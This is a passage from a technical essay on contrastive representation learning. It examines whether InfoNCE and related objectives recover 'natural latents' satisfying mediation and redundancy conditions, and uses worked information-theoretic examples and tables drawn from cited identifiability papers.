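1. For a given x₁, one candidate comes from p(x₂ | x₁) and the others from p(x₂). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate is the true partner is proportional to its density ratio, p(x₂ | x₁) / p(x₂). This calculation appears in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the loss.

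2. InfoNCE is lowest when the classifier outputs these probabilities. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score does not change them. The optimal score is therefore log [ p(x₂ | x₁) / p(x₂) ] + c(x₁), where c can be any function. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, give an equivalent formula, with a free term in whichever variable stays fixed while the candidates vary.

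3. The score depends on x₁ only through the encoder, so write it as s(g(x₁), x₂). Rearranging gives p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) exp s(g(x₁), x₂) / exp c(x₁). Since this density must integrate to 1, exp c(x₁) is the average of exp s(g(x₁), x₂) over unrelated x₂. So c(x₁) also depends on x₁ only through g(x₁).

4. The right-hand side now depends on x₁ only through g(x₁). This is the condition for predictive sufficiency, so g(X₁) is a mediator.

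If the score also uses an encoder for the second view, that encoder's output is also a mediator, by the same reasoning. Each encoder's output then determines the natural latent by itself.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) warns that the free term c(x₁) could distort a representation, and removes it by adding a class for batches in which no candidate is the true partner. This improved estimates of mutual information but not the performance of learned representations on later tasks. A possible reason performance did not improve is that, by the third step, the representation already determines the free term at the optimum.

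The derivation works with any number of negatives, even one, but the value of the loss is less reliable. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, the partner distribution diverges by 2 bits from the distribution of the negatives, yet the InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed about 1.19 bits with four candidates or 1.93 bits with 64. A small batch can therefore understate how much the views share, even though the optimal score is the same.

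Lin and Mei also show that, in the limit of many negatives, the information loss is at most the gap between the InfoNCE loss and its lowest possible value. For example, consider the four equally likely vowels, with codes of length 1 and τ = 0.1. An encoder that places the vowels at the corners of a regular tetrahedron comes within 0.00001 bits of the lowest loss. An encoder that merges them into two pairs, at opposite points of the sphere, stays 1 bit above the lowest loss, which equals the information it discards.

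An encoder can keep all of Λ without reaching the minimum, as the tetrahedron does. If Λ is an exact natural latent, the log density ratio is −log P(λ) for two views that share the value λ, and minus infinity for two views whose values differ, because such pairs never occur. A bounded similarity can approach this optimum but cannot reach it.

This also limits what Lin and Mei's finite-sample theorem can establish about natural latents. The theorem bounds the information loss by a sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n for n training pairs, and an approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. But it assumes that the density ratio has a positive lower bound over all pairs, which rules out any exact natural latent other than a constant.

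### Extra information and unreadable codes

X₁ is itself a mediator, so an encoder that copies its input satisfies everything derived above. The natural latent is a function of each view, so the raw photograph already carries it, and the result guarantees only that training has not discarded it. With a fully flexible similarity function, InfoNCE does not penalize the encoder for keeping the mug's brightness or even the noise in single pixels, since the similarity need not depend on them. Likewise, if a language model can still access every earlier word, those words are a trivial mediator between the earlier text and what follows.

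An inner-product score is more selective. If it reaches the InfoNCE optimum and two photographs have the same conditional distribution of partners, their scores differ by the same constant for every candidate. If the candidates' codes also vary in every direction, the two photographs must have the same code. The representation then keeps only what affects the prediction of X₂, so it is the smallest mediator that the encoder can compute from X₁. But this proof requires the optimum to be attainable, and it is not attainable for a non-constant exact natural latent. In that case, the proof at most suggests what to expect from encoders that come close to the optimum.

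Even a representation that contains no extra information about the views can be hard to read, because the theorem allows any invertible relabelling. With extra information, the natural latent may be spread over several coordinates. For X₁ = (A, B), an encoder could output B and a bit that records whether A and B differ. Together the two outputs determine A, but each is independent of A. A linear regression on both predicts A no better than a constant does. The same problem arises in Lin and Mei's regression example. Their general theorem guarantees that some function of the representation predicts the target, but a linear function may fail unless the part of the input that a linear encoder discards averages to zero given the part it keeps.

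Howe and Wingate (2026) report in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* that language models can compartmentalise concepts that appear in several forms in training data, such as facts in English and Swahili or functions in Python and Haskell. This is compatible with the theorem, because two separate copies of a fact still determine the fact. A model can therefore carry a natural latent without having one place where a researcher could read or change it. If the English and Swahili versions rarely appear together, the model seldom has to predict one from the other, so the argument gives no reason to expect the model to merge them.

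### When no natural latent exists

A natural latent need not exist, and Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to satisfy the two conditions only approximately. The earlier example with products of bits has no natural latent. In it, X₁ = A·B and X₂ = A·C, where A, B and C are independent fair bits. The chance that X₂ is 1 is 1/2 if X₁ is 1, and 1/6 if X₁ is 0, so an encoder for X₁ must keep X₁ in full to predict X₂ as well as possible. By symmetry, an encoder for X₂ must keep X₂ in full. Both encoders predict as well as possible and keep no superfluous information, yet neither representation is a function of the other. Every redund in this example is a constant, so the theorem that a mediator determines every redund implies only that both representations determine a constant.

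Some pairs of views fall in between, with a common part that is informative but does not mediate. The common part is a redund, so any perfect predictor must still carry it. The predictor must also carry any other information that helps predict the other view, and that information may differ between views.

### Prediction and alignment limit a representation from opposite sides

By contrast, the perfectly aligned optimum of the alignment-and-entropy objective in the content theorems is a redund, so if a natural latent exists, the representation is a function of it. The InfoNCE optimum with a flexible similarity is a mediator, so it must contain all the information in the natural latent. The table applies both conditions to X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C), whose natural latent is A.

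| Representation of X₁ | Redund | Mediator | Bits of information about X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | Yes | No | 0 |
| A | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| A and B | No | Yes | 1 |
| B | No | No | 0 |

A constant representation satisfies the alignment objective, and the entropy term is there to exclude it. When the objective is prediction, a representation that contains both A and B satisfies it, and only some pressure to compress would exclude B.

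When no natural latent exists, the two objectives can require incompatible representations. Suppose a mug's height is the same in both photographs, while its brightness is an independent fair bit that augmentation copies half the time and redraws otherwise. The brightness matches in three quarters of the pairs, and each photograph's brightness gives about 0.19 bits of information about the other's. A perfectly aligned encoder must discard brightness, but an encoder at the InfoNCE optimum must keep it, because a match in brightness is evidence that two photographs belong together.

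An encoder trained with InfoNCE may or may not keep the brightness. If it has only as many outputs as there are content variables, it has none left for brightness after encoding the content. If it has spare outputs and its similarity function can represent the density ratio, it lowers its loss by encoding the brightness too.

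## The view that the loss does not settle what a network learns

The mug's brightness is one case in which the same data and loss can lead to different codes. Sceptics argue more generally that many encoders can reach the lowest loss, some of them useless, and that the architecture and training procedure determine which one a network learns. They conclude that a theorem about the minimisers of a loss explains little about trained networks.

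### Perfect agreement on a finite training set

Most of the theorems so far describe population optima, but training enforces agreement only on the pairs in the training set. Karakasis and Saad present a construction by Karakasis and Sidiropoulos that exploits this difference.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of mug photographs, and each encoder outputs one number, with mean 0 and variance 1 over the training set. Both encoders could output √500 (about 22.4) for one arbitrarily chosen pair, −√500 for another, and 0 for the other 998. These outputs meet both constraints and match within every pair, so their correlation is 1, yet they reveal only whether a photograph belongs to one of the two chosen pairs. With D outputs per encoder, the same construction requires D + 1 pairs with non-zero outputs.

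Any list of 1,000 numbers with the right mean and variance is an optimal code. If no two photographs are identical, a flexible enough network can output the n-th number for both photographs in the n-th pair. It could reach the same loss if someone shuffled the photographs so that no pair showed the same mug, so the set of optimal codes does not depend on the data.

Barlow Twins has the same problem, and so does VICReg, a related method that penalises outputs for varying too little or for correlating with one another. InfoNCE also has it when the set of training pairs is fixed, because exchanging the codes of two pairs leaves the average loss unchanged. A network that memorises the pairs can therefore assign the codes in any order.

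Requiring the codes to reconstruct the photographs helps only a little. It stops the encoders from giving 998 pairs the same code, but a flexible decoder can memorise which photograph belongs to which arbitrary number.

### Why every kernel correlation can equal one

When applied to neural networks, this argument assumes that they are flexible enough. For kernel CCA, Malte Kuss and Thore Graepel proved the failure by counting dimensions. Kernel CCA replaces each linear projection with a weighted sum of N similarity functions, one for each training example in that view. With a Gaussian kernel, the similarity between x and x′ is exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²).

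1. If the training examples are all different, the N × N matrix of their similarities is invertible. Some choice of weights therefore produces any desired list of N outputs.

2. Correlation ignores the mean, so subtract it from each list. What remains is every list that sums to zero, a space of N − 1 dimensions.

3. The other view produces exactly the same space. Every list from one view has an identical partner from the other, so all N − 1 canonical correlations equal 1, whatever the data.

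Two subspaces of an N-dimensional space must overlap if their dimensions add up to more than N. With 100 examples, the Gaussian kernel gives each view a 99-dimensional subspace, so the two must overlap. Linear CCA on two views with ten measurements each gives subspaces of at most 10 dimensions, so they need not overlap, and a perfect correlation would be evidence that the views share something.

The usual remedy is to penalise functions with a large norm. Kenji Fukumizu, Francis Bach and Arthur Gretton proved that, under regularity conditions, the estimated functions then converge to the population optimum if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the data grow. But that optimum maximises correlation, which need not recover a latent factor. Moreover, as the kernel gets narrower, the penalised correlation approaches 1/(1 + λ) for any data, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Karakasis and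 Saad conclude that a reported correlation is informative only when compared with the value the same settings give for unrelated views.

### What the finite-sample bound covers

For neural encoders, the closest result that Karakasis and Saad know of is the bound by Lyu and colleagues on how strongly the learned shared block depends on the private factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most a constant times

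( D·R_N + √(log(1/δ)/N) + ν² )^(2/3),

where D is the number of shared components. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the network class can fit random labels on N examples. The mismatch ν measures how far the best encoder in the class is from an exact solution. For fully connected networks with bounded weights, R_N shrinks as N^(−1/2), and raising that to the power 2/3 gives the N^(−1/3) rate. More data do not reduce ν.

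A class of networks that can assign arbitrary outputs to any N examples can also fit random labels, so its R_N does not shrink and the bound becomes uninformative. A larger network usually reduces ν but increases R_N. The bound is therefore only a partial reply to the sceptic, because it shows that limited flexibility can keep private information out of the code but does not cover networks large enough to memorise their training sets. Zero error also does not guarantee that the block contains the whole shared factor. That requires an invertible encoder, and in practice Lyu and colleagues only encourage invertibility by adding a reconstruction penalty on the training examples.

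### Equal losses with unlimited data

More data would not remove every ambiguity. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which each input is a long list of signs, +1 or −1. The first k signs determine the label. Augmentation leaves these unchanged and multiplies all the others by a single random number between 0 and 1. This never changes a sign, so any augmented version reveals the entire original input.

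Suppose all inputs are equally likely and one encoder reaches the lowest loss using only the first k signs. A second encoder can recover the original input, swap its first k signs with k others, and then apply the first encoder. The swap does not change the distribution of matching or non-matching codes, so the loss is the same, but the second encoder's code is unrelated to the label.

The table gives the contrastive loss and the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the label from the code.

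| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Trained nonlinear network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Trained linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Of the three trained encoders, the linear one had the worst loss and the best accuracy. A linear function cannot undo the random scaling, so a linear encoder can align its codes only by relying on the first k signs. A nonlinear network can recover the other signs and use those instead.

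The exact natural latent in this example is the full list of signs, because each view determines the signs and only the independent random scalings remain once they are known. The theory of natural latents does not favor the k useful signs over any others, so it cannot predict which signs a small encoder will keep.

Saunshi and colleagues conclude that when augmentations never overlap, meaning that no two inputs can produce the same augmented version, any useful guarantee of accuracy must take into account the class of encoders, not just the augmentations and the value of the loss. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022) proves guarantees of this kind, showing that a suitable architecture can succeed with fewer output dimensions and therefore less data. It leaves open how the optimiser affects the result and whether similar guarantees hold for InfoNCE.

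### Pairs that leave some latents fixed

The choice of pairs can also make the loss favour the wrong encoder. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that InfoNCE recovers latents on a sphere up to a rotation. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) identify a diversity condition that this recovery needs. For almost every latent z, the partner z̃ must have a positive probability of falling in any region of the latent space that has positive probability overall.

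The von Mises–Fisher distribution satisfies this condition because its density is positive everywhere. An augmentation that never changes a mug's height violates it, because a tall mug is never paired with a short one. Any pair of views with a non-constant redund also violates it.

To see what goes wrong, split the latent into a part u that stays fixed within each pair and a part v that varies. The proof compares a rotation with an encoder that shrinks v slightly:

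h(u, v) = (u, λv) / ‖(u, λv)‖, with λ just below 1.

Matching latents share u, so giving u more weight brings their codes closer together. For example, let u = 0.6 and v and ṽ be vectors of length 0.8, at 60 degrees to each other. A rotation gives the codes an inner product of 0.68, and the new encoder with λ = 0.9 gives about 0.70. Shrinking v also makes the codes less evenly spread, but this raises the loss only negligibly when λ is close enough to 1, because the spread term is flat at the uniform distribution. The new encoder therefore has a lower loss than any rotation.

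This encoder is still invertible, so the theorem shows only that the best code distorts distances, not that it loses information. But encoders that lose information can reach an even lower loss. With three-dimensional latents, one coordinate fixed, κ = 1/τ and τ = 0.3, a rotation has a limiting loss of about −1.4. Codes that match perfectly within each positive pair and cover the sphere evenly would have a loss of about −1.9. An encoder can approach this value by mapping inputs onto a long curve wound around the sphere, with position along it determined by u alone, because gaps between the curve's turns barely affect the spread term if they are small relative to the temperature. Such a code discards v and makes u very hard to decode linearly.

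Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested how well latents on a sphere could be recovered from observations generated in five different ways. The table gives R², averaged over five runs. The first two columns of results use a general-purpose network and ordinary InfoNCE.

| How latents become observations | All latents vary | One latent fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, matched encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
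| No change | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | Not available |
| Separate rotations of patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Linear recovery failed in most cases when one latent was fixed, even when the observations were the latents themselves. The spiral was an exception, though its results varied widely between runs. Where R² was close to zero, a linear readout could not recover even the fixed latent, as one would expect if the codes followed a coiled curve.

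The corrected loss draws its negatives from latents with the same u as the original. Rotations then minimise the loss, but so do other encoders. R² was close to two thirds, perhaps because the encoder recovered the two varying coordinates and ignored the third. Encoding u does not help to distinguish the partner from the negatives if they all share u.

The matched encoders did best, but Zaliaduonis and colleagues designed each one to invert the process that generated its data, which comes close to giving it the answer. The result is good evidence that architecture can determine which solution a network learns when the loss does not, but weak evidence that ordinary architectures lead to the right one.

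For a more realistic test, they trained three networks of about 11 million parameters each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A convolutional network, which processes neighbouring pixels together, classified the images most accurately. A vision transformer, which works on small patches, came second, and a plain network that treats the image as an unstructured list of numbers came last. The gap between best and worst widened when they left out cropping. This fits their account, but CIFAR-10 does not come with true latents, so accuracy may reflect how well each architecture suits image classification rather than how well it recovers latents.

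### A theory that covers training

Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept much of this criticism but want to extend identifiability theory rather than abandon it. They argue that a guarantee matters only if it describes what happens in experiments or helps to develop a theory that does. Existing theorems mostly assume unlimited data and complete training, leave out how researchers initialise a network, and model augmentations too simply to represent a heavy crop.

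The assumption of complete training matters because the loss can be very close to its minimum while the network is still far from the ideal solution. In grokking, for example, the training loss levels off long before the network finds a solution that generalises. A theorem about exact minimisers does not distinguish between these stages.

Reizinger and colleagues propose singular identifiability theory, which they describe as a blueprint for a future theory. It is named after singular learning theory, which adapted learning theory to neural networks. The programme would prioritise studying how training converges, how finite samples and batch size affect recovery, and how architecture, augmentation, initialisation and the optimiser influence the result. Their questions include whether practitioners can use finite-sample results to determine how much data they need and how varied it should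 be, and why encoders sometimes recover latents when no theorem implies that they should.

They also call for a wider range of test tasks and for ImageNet-sized synthetic datasets with known latents. Researchers usually judge an encoder by how well its codes classify ImageNet photographs, which tests only the latents that matter for the class. An encoder that also captures an object's orientation scores no higher for it, and encoders that capture more latents sometimes score slightly lower.

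An opposing view is that progress comes mainly from larger models and more data, so practitioners can do without such a theory. Reizinger and colleagues reply that a larger training set may improve results on unfamiliar data simply by including more examples like it. In that case, the improvement would not show that the network had recovered the underlying latents.

### Recovery from a bias towards simple functions

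If several solutions minimize the loss, a consistent preference among them might be enough to identify the latents. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove a result of this kind when the preference is for simple functions.

The latents are d signs, z₁ to z_d, and an invertible function maps them to the observation x, a longer list of signs. An encoder maps x to a code of d signs, and a separate function for each task computes the answer from the code. Any function of d signs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of those signs. Its degree is the number of signs in the largest product that appears in the sum. Zhang and colleagues assume that training minimises the total degree of the encoder and the task functions.

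For a single task, computing the answer directly from x is never more complex than going through a separate code. With many tasks, a shared code can reduce total complexity because the network needs only one encoder. But this benefit requires the tasks to be simpler on average under some codes than others. If researchers draw tasks uniformly from all possible functions of the latents, average complexity is the same for every invertible code, because switching codes only rearranges the set of functions, making some tasks simpler and others more complex.

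The main theorem assumes a task distribution that favors simple tasks. To generate each task, one draws a maximum degree k between 1 and d, where every value has nonzero probability, and then draws a function of the latents with degree at most k. As the number of tasks grows, the code with the lowest average cost recovers each latent individually, up to order and sign.

Suppose the latent z₁ records whether a mug is tall and z₂ records whether the light is bright. An alternative code stores w₁ = z₁ and w₂ = z₁z₂, which records whether the two signs match. Since z₂ = w₁w₂, nearly every task of degree 1 in the true latents has degree 2 in the alternative code. Tasks drawn from all functions nearly always have degree 2 in both. If 10% of draws have k = 1, the average degree per task is 1.9 in the true latents and 2 in the alternative code. The encoder's complexity becomes negligible when spread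 over enough tasks, so even this small difference determines which code is simpler overall.

This is more specific than block-identifiability, which would treat the two codes as equivalent. The extra precision comes from assuming that tasks tend to be simple in the true latents. If tasks were usually simple in w₁ and w₂, the same theorem would select those instead. The theorem therefore identifies the variables that make a network's tasks simple, which need not be those that generated the data.

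Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires some tasks of degree 1, though they conjecture that many settings do not need such tasks. They suggest that next-token prediction and contrastive learning both amount to solving many tasks at once, but the theorem does not show that those tasks have the required distribution. The theorem also lets the number of tasks grow without limit and requires correct answers for every possible latent. A preference for simplicity should count against encoders that number their training examples, but the theorem does not show that this preference rules them out on a finite training set.

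What a network learns also depends on which functions its architecture makes simple. Zhang and colleagues prove that the recovery result still holds if the architecture preserves the degree of every product of signs. For some architectures that don't preserve it, the code that is simplest for the network can be a complicated function of the latents.

They illustrate this with networks that fit polynomials. A standard network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, can fit a quadratic curve closely over the training range but fails outside it. Replacing half of the units with ones that square their input or pass it through unchanged greatly improved its predictions there. The same change reduced a transformer's errors in predicting how objects move and collide when their speeds and sizes differed from those in training. The transformers with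 and without the change both fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the training loss did not indicate which would generalise better.

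## Whether the recovered latents meet the mediation and redundancy conditions

Suppose that training recovers the latent covered by an identifiability theorem. It is a natural latent only if each view determines it (redundancy) and the views are independent given it (mediation). We can check both conditions from each model's assumptions alone.

| Model | Latent in question | Redundancy | Mediation | Exact natural latent |
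|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views linked only through a shared factor | The shared factor g | Yes | Yes | g |
| Content and style, where new style depends on old | The content | Yes | No | None |
| Content and style, where new style ignores old | The content | Yes | Yes | The content |
| Picture and caption | The content | Yes | Only if the two versions of the style are independent given the content | The content, if it mediates |
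| Augmentations of one image | The original image | Usually not | Yes | Depends on the overlap between images |
| Views independent given a class label | The label | Yes, if each view has one possible label | Yes | The label |
| Latents on a sphere or in a box | Each view's own latents | No | Yes, trivially | None |
| Three or more views, some latents missing from some views | The content of all the views | Yes | Usually not | Usually none |

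A "No" means that Wentworth and Lorell's argument for shared concepts does not cover the theorem's latent. The theorem may still recover that latent perfectly.

### A shared factor that is the only link

Lyu et al. and Karakasis and Sidiropoulos assume that any single view determines the shared factor g and that the views are independent given g. These are the redundancy and mediation conditions, so g is a natural latent by assumption.

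Karakasis and Saad prove that, under these assumptions, if each view determines a variable w and the views are independent given w, then w is an invertible function of g. A mediator determines every redund, and the proof applies this rule in each direction between w and g. The result matches the uniqueness of natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell had already proved without assuming a model of how g produces the views.

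Karakasis and Saad reach the result from information theory, where g lies at the meeting point of two definitions of common information. One is the common part of Gács and Körner. For the other, Aaron Wyner looked in 1975 among the mediators W for the one that carries the least information about the views, I(X₁, X₂; W). The two answers lie on either side of the mutual information:

entropy of the common part ≤ I(X₁; X₂) ≤ Wyner's common information.

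For discrete views, all three are equal exactly when a natural latent exists. One can then write the views as (X₁′, V) and (X₂′, V), where V is the natural latent and X₁′ and X₂′ are independent given V. If g is continuous, both outer quantities are infinite, so comparing bits cannot single it out, and the proposition is needed instead.

Training does not test for mediation. Karakasis and Saad point out that objectives of this kind reward agreement between the codes, while conditional independence is only assumed of the data. The codes can still agree perfectly if something besides g also links the views.

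### Content that leaves some dependence unexplained

In the model of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the content is a redund by construction. The step of their proof that removes style also shows that any smooth function that always takes the same value on both images depends only on the content. The content is therefore the common part among smooth functions.

Mediation depends on how the augmentation chooses the new style. The images are independent given the content only if the old and new styles are also independent given the content. The theorems allow augmentations that meet this condition but do not require them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues remark that their setting does not satisfy the independence of views given content that some other theories assume.

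An example with bits makes the gap measurable. Let C and S₁ be independent fair bits. The views are X₁ = (C, S₁) and X₂ = (C, S₂), where S₂ differs from S₁ with probability q, independently of C. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, every combination of S₁ and S₂ can occur with either value of C. A function of one view that always equals a function of the other therefore cannot depend on the style bits, so the common part is C. Its mediation error is

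I(X₁; X₂ | C) = I(S₁; S₂) = 1 − h(q), where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q).

The binary entropy h(q) is the uncertainty about whether the style bit changed. All quantities in the table are in bits. The fourth column adds one bit for C to the value from Wyner's formula for a pair of correlated bits.

| q | Entropy of the common part | Mutual information | Wyner's common information | Mediation error of the common part |
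|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

For q strictly between 0 and 1, C is a natural latent only at q = 0.5, where the second style bit is independent of the first. At other values in that range no exact natural latent exists, because it would have to be the common part, C, which fails mediation. The mediation error approaches 1 bit as q approaches 0, but it is 0 at q = 0, where the style never changes and so becomes part of the content. Mediation is therefore worst when augmentations change the style only rarely.

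The content theorems assume continuous latents, for which the mediation error can be infinite. Suppose a photograph's brightness is independent of its content, and augmentation leaves the brightness unchanged with probability p and otherwise redraws it independently. Divide the range of brightness into n equally likely bands. Two matching images fall in the same band with probability at least p, while two unrelated images do so with probability 1/n. This difference implies that the dependence between the bands is at least p log₂ n − 1 bits. Sorting values into bands cannot create dependence, so the mediation error is at least this large. For p = 0.5 and a million bands, the bound is about 9 bits, and it grows without limit as the bands get narrower.

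The same argument applies whenever a continuous style variable has some chance of staying exactly the same given the content. The assumptions of von Kügelgen and colleagues allow this, and it happens in three of the four settings in their artificial data, where each style variable stays unchanged a quarter of the time. In the fourth, every style variable changes by a Gaussian step from its old value, so mediation fails there too. A digital photograph has finitely many pixel values, so the error is finite, but it can still be large. For example, if brightness has 256 equally likely levels and is copied half the time and redrawn otherwise, the mediation error is about 3 bits.

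### The original image as a mediator

Some variable always explains the dependence between two augmentations of one photograph, namely the photograph itself. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, write the probability of a pair of augmented views as

p(x₁, x₂) = Σ p(z) p(x₁ | z) p(x₂ | z),

where the sum runs over original images z. The program chooses the two augmentations independently, so the original is a mediator. It is usually not a redund, because a crop showing only a patch of white wall could have come from many photographs.

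The example with bits fits this description. Let the original be (C, S), and let each augmentation flip S independently with probability about 0.053. The two views' style bits then differ 10% of the time. Wyner proved that for two bits related in this way, a hidden bit like S is the least informative mediator. The original therefore carries the 1.87 bits in the table, but the two views together do not determine it, because when both show a style of 0, the original's style is still 1 about 0.3% of the time.

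At the other extreme, suppose that no two photographs in a collection can produce the same augmented view. Either view then determines which photograph it came from, so the photograph's identity is both a redund and a mediator. For 50,000 equally likely photographs, the exact natural latent is an index carrying 15.6 bits of information, which a network that memorises its training images can encode. So the two conditions, applied to a finite training set, do not distinguish a general concept from an index of examples.

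Johnson and colleagues also give a way to describe everything between these extremes. They look for functions f, with variance 1 unless constant, whose average over the possible partners of a view is proportional to their value at the view itself:

E[ f(x₂) | x₁ ] = λ f(x₁), with λ between 0 and 1.

These are the eigenfunctions of a random walk that steps from each view to one of its possible partners. The average squared difference between f(x₁) and f(x₂) is 2 − 2λ, so a function with λ = 1 is the same in both views, which makes it a redund. The views share a function only partly when λ is smaller. In the example, C has λ = 1 and the style bit has λ = 1 − 2q, or 0.8 at q = 0.1.

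An exact natural latent exists if and only if every λ is 0 or 1. If one exists, predicting a function of the partner means averaging that function over all views with the same value of the latent. Averaging again changes nothing, so λ² = λ. Conversely, if every λ is 0 or 1, the best prediction of any function of the partner uses only functions with λ = 1. These functions are all redunds, so together they form a redund that mediates.

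Contrastive training need not recover only functions with λ = 1. The representation that Johnson and colleagues prove optimal consists of the functions with the largest λ, as many as its dimensions allow. It minimises the worst-case error of linear predictors for targets that change little between views. With enough dimensions it would include the style bit as well as C, since a function with λ = 0.8 helps predict many such targets.

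The random walk also illustrates an example from Wentworth and Lorell, who expect a natural latent between two distant moments of a process if part of its state persists and the rest gets scrambled. After ten steps of the walk with q = 0.1, C is unchanged, while λ for the style bit has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The mediation error between the first and last views is only about 0.008 bits.

### Theories in which the label mediates

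Several theories of contrastive learning assume that the two views are independent given a class label such as "car". Sanjeev Arora and colleagues introduced this assumption in 2019, and Jason Lee and colleagues later used an approximate version. In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025) use the assumption to derive bounds that link the contrastive loss to the loss of a classifier trained on the representation. They also assume that each view belongs to exactly one class. Under these two assumptions, the label is an exact natural latent, though they do not describe it that way.

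For augmented images, the independence assumption is hard to believe. Two crops of one red car tend to share the paint colour and the street behind it, which the label "car" does not determine. *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) raises the same objection, following Jeff HaoChen and colleagues, who observed in 2021 that views of one natural image stay strongly correlated even given the label. The resulting mediation error can be large. If 50,000 photographs fall into ten equal classes and no two photographs can produce the same view, the label accounts for 3.3 of the 15.6 bits that the views share, and the other 12.3 bits are mediation error.

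Zhang and colleagues replace independence with overlap between augmentations. For example, photographs of two different cars can both yield a close crop of a tyre. Two photographs are linked if some augmented view could have come from either one. An encoder that perfectly aligns every pair of views from the same photograph must give linked photographs the same code, so all photographs connected by a chain of links share one code. The common part of the views records which group a photograph belongs to.

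If the links connect every car to every other car but never a car to a pen, the common part is the class. Alignment can then recover the class label even though the label does not meet the mediation condition. Weak augmentation leaves each class split into many small groups, and overly strong augmentation joins different classes. Real crops of two tyres rarely match pixel for pixel, so in practice the argument also needs an encoder that treats very similar crops alike.

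### Latents that vary in every pair

In the sphere model of Zimmermann and colleagues, the views have no common part beyond a constant, because the joint density of the two latents is positive everywhere. A constant mediates only between independent views, and these views are dependent, so no exact natural latent exists.

In three dimensions with κ = 10, the views still have about 2.9 bits of mutual information, but none of it belongs to the common part. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, the coordinates of the latent direction are the non-constant functions with the largest λ, which is 0.9. The box model's density is also positive everywhere, so it has no exact natural latent either. Separate Gaussian noise in each view also removes exact redundancy.

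Contrastive training nevertheless recovers the latents up to a rotation if the theorem's assumptions hold. The learned code determines the image it encodes, so it is trivially a mediator, just as the image itself is. It is not a redund, because the other image in the pair has a different code.

This is consistent with the proof by Wentworth and Lorell that only a natural latent guarantees translation, because their guarantee has to hold whichever mediator Bob uses. The sphere theorem applies only to latents that are uniform on a sphere, with partners that follow the assumed distribution. Identifiability in this model comes from that restriction, so it does not support claims about minds that may use quite different latents.

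### Three or more views

With more than two views, a latent may link some of them without reaching the others. Karakasis and Saad discuss an example by Wei Liu, Ge Xu and Biao Chen, in which every pair of views shares something that the third view lacks. Add a bit C that all three views contain, and drop the private parts:

X₁ = (C, U, V), X₂ = (C, V, T), X₃ = (C, T, U),

where C, U, V and T are independent fair bits. The content common to all three views is C. Given C, each view still has 2 bits of entropy, but all three together have only 3. The mediation error of C is therefore 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3 bits.

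Each pair of views has an exact natural latent, which is (C, V) for the first two views. A natural latent for the whole set would satisfy both conditions for every pair, so all the pairs would have to share it. The three pairs have three different natural latents, so the whole set has none.

Adding views can make it harder for one latent to meet both conditions. In this example, a pair of views has a common part of 2 bits and a smallest mediator of 2 bits. For all three views, the common part is 1 bit and the smallest mediator is 4 bits. In general, adding a view never lowers Wyner's common information or enlarges the common part.

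The speech experiment of Karakasis and Sidiropoulos has this structure, with phoneme labels as the third view. Even if each view determined the phoneme exactly, the phoneme would not mediate between the two recordings, because the speaker's identity would still link them.

In Yao and colleagues' model, each subset of views has its own block of shared latents. If all the latents are independent, the block for any two views is an exact natural latent over that pair. The block for all the views usually isn't a natural latent over the whole set, because some of the views also share other latents. If the latents depend on one another, even the block for two views may fail to mediate between them.

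Extra views can also make mediation sufficient to identify a latent that no view determines. Suppose three inspectors each judge whether a mug's glaze is matt or glossy. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. All eight combinations of verdicts can occur, so every redund is constant. But the frequencies of the eight combinations determine the proportion of glossy mugs and each inspector's error rates, up to swapping the names of the two glazes.

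This follows from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal, which Karakasis and Saad state for any number of views. For three views and a latent with m values, it requires

κ₁ + κ₂ + κ₃ ≥ 2m + 2.

Here κᵢ is the largest k such that view i's distributions under any k values of the latent are linearly independent. Each inspector has κ = 2, so the sum is 6, the minimum required for a two-valued latent. With two views, the sum would have to be at least 2m + 1, which is impossible because neither κ can exceed m.

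The theorem identifies how often each glaze occurs and how it affects the verdicts, but the glaze of a particular mug stays uncertain. It also compares only latents with the same number of values. The first two inspectors' verdicts together form a four-valued latent that is also a mediator but does not determine the glaze.

### Other meanings of redundancy

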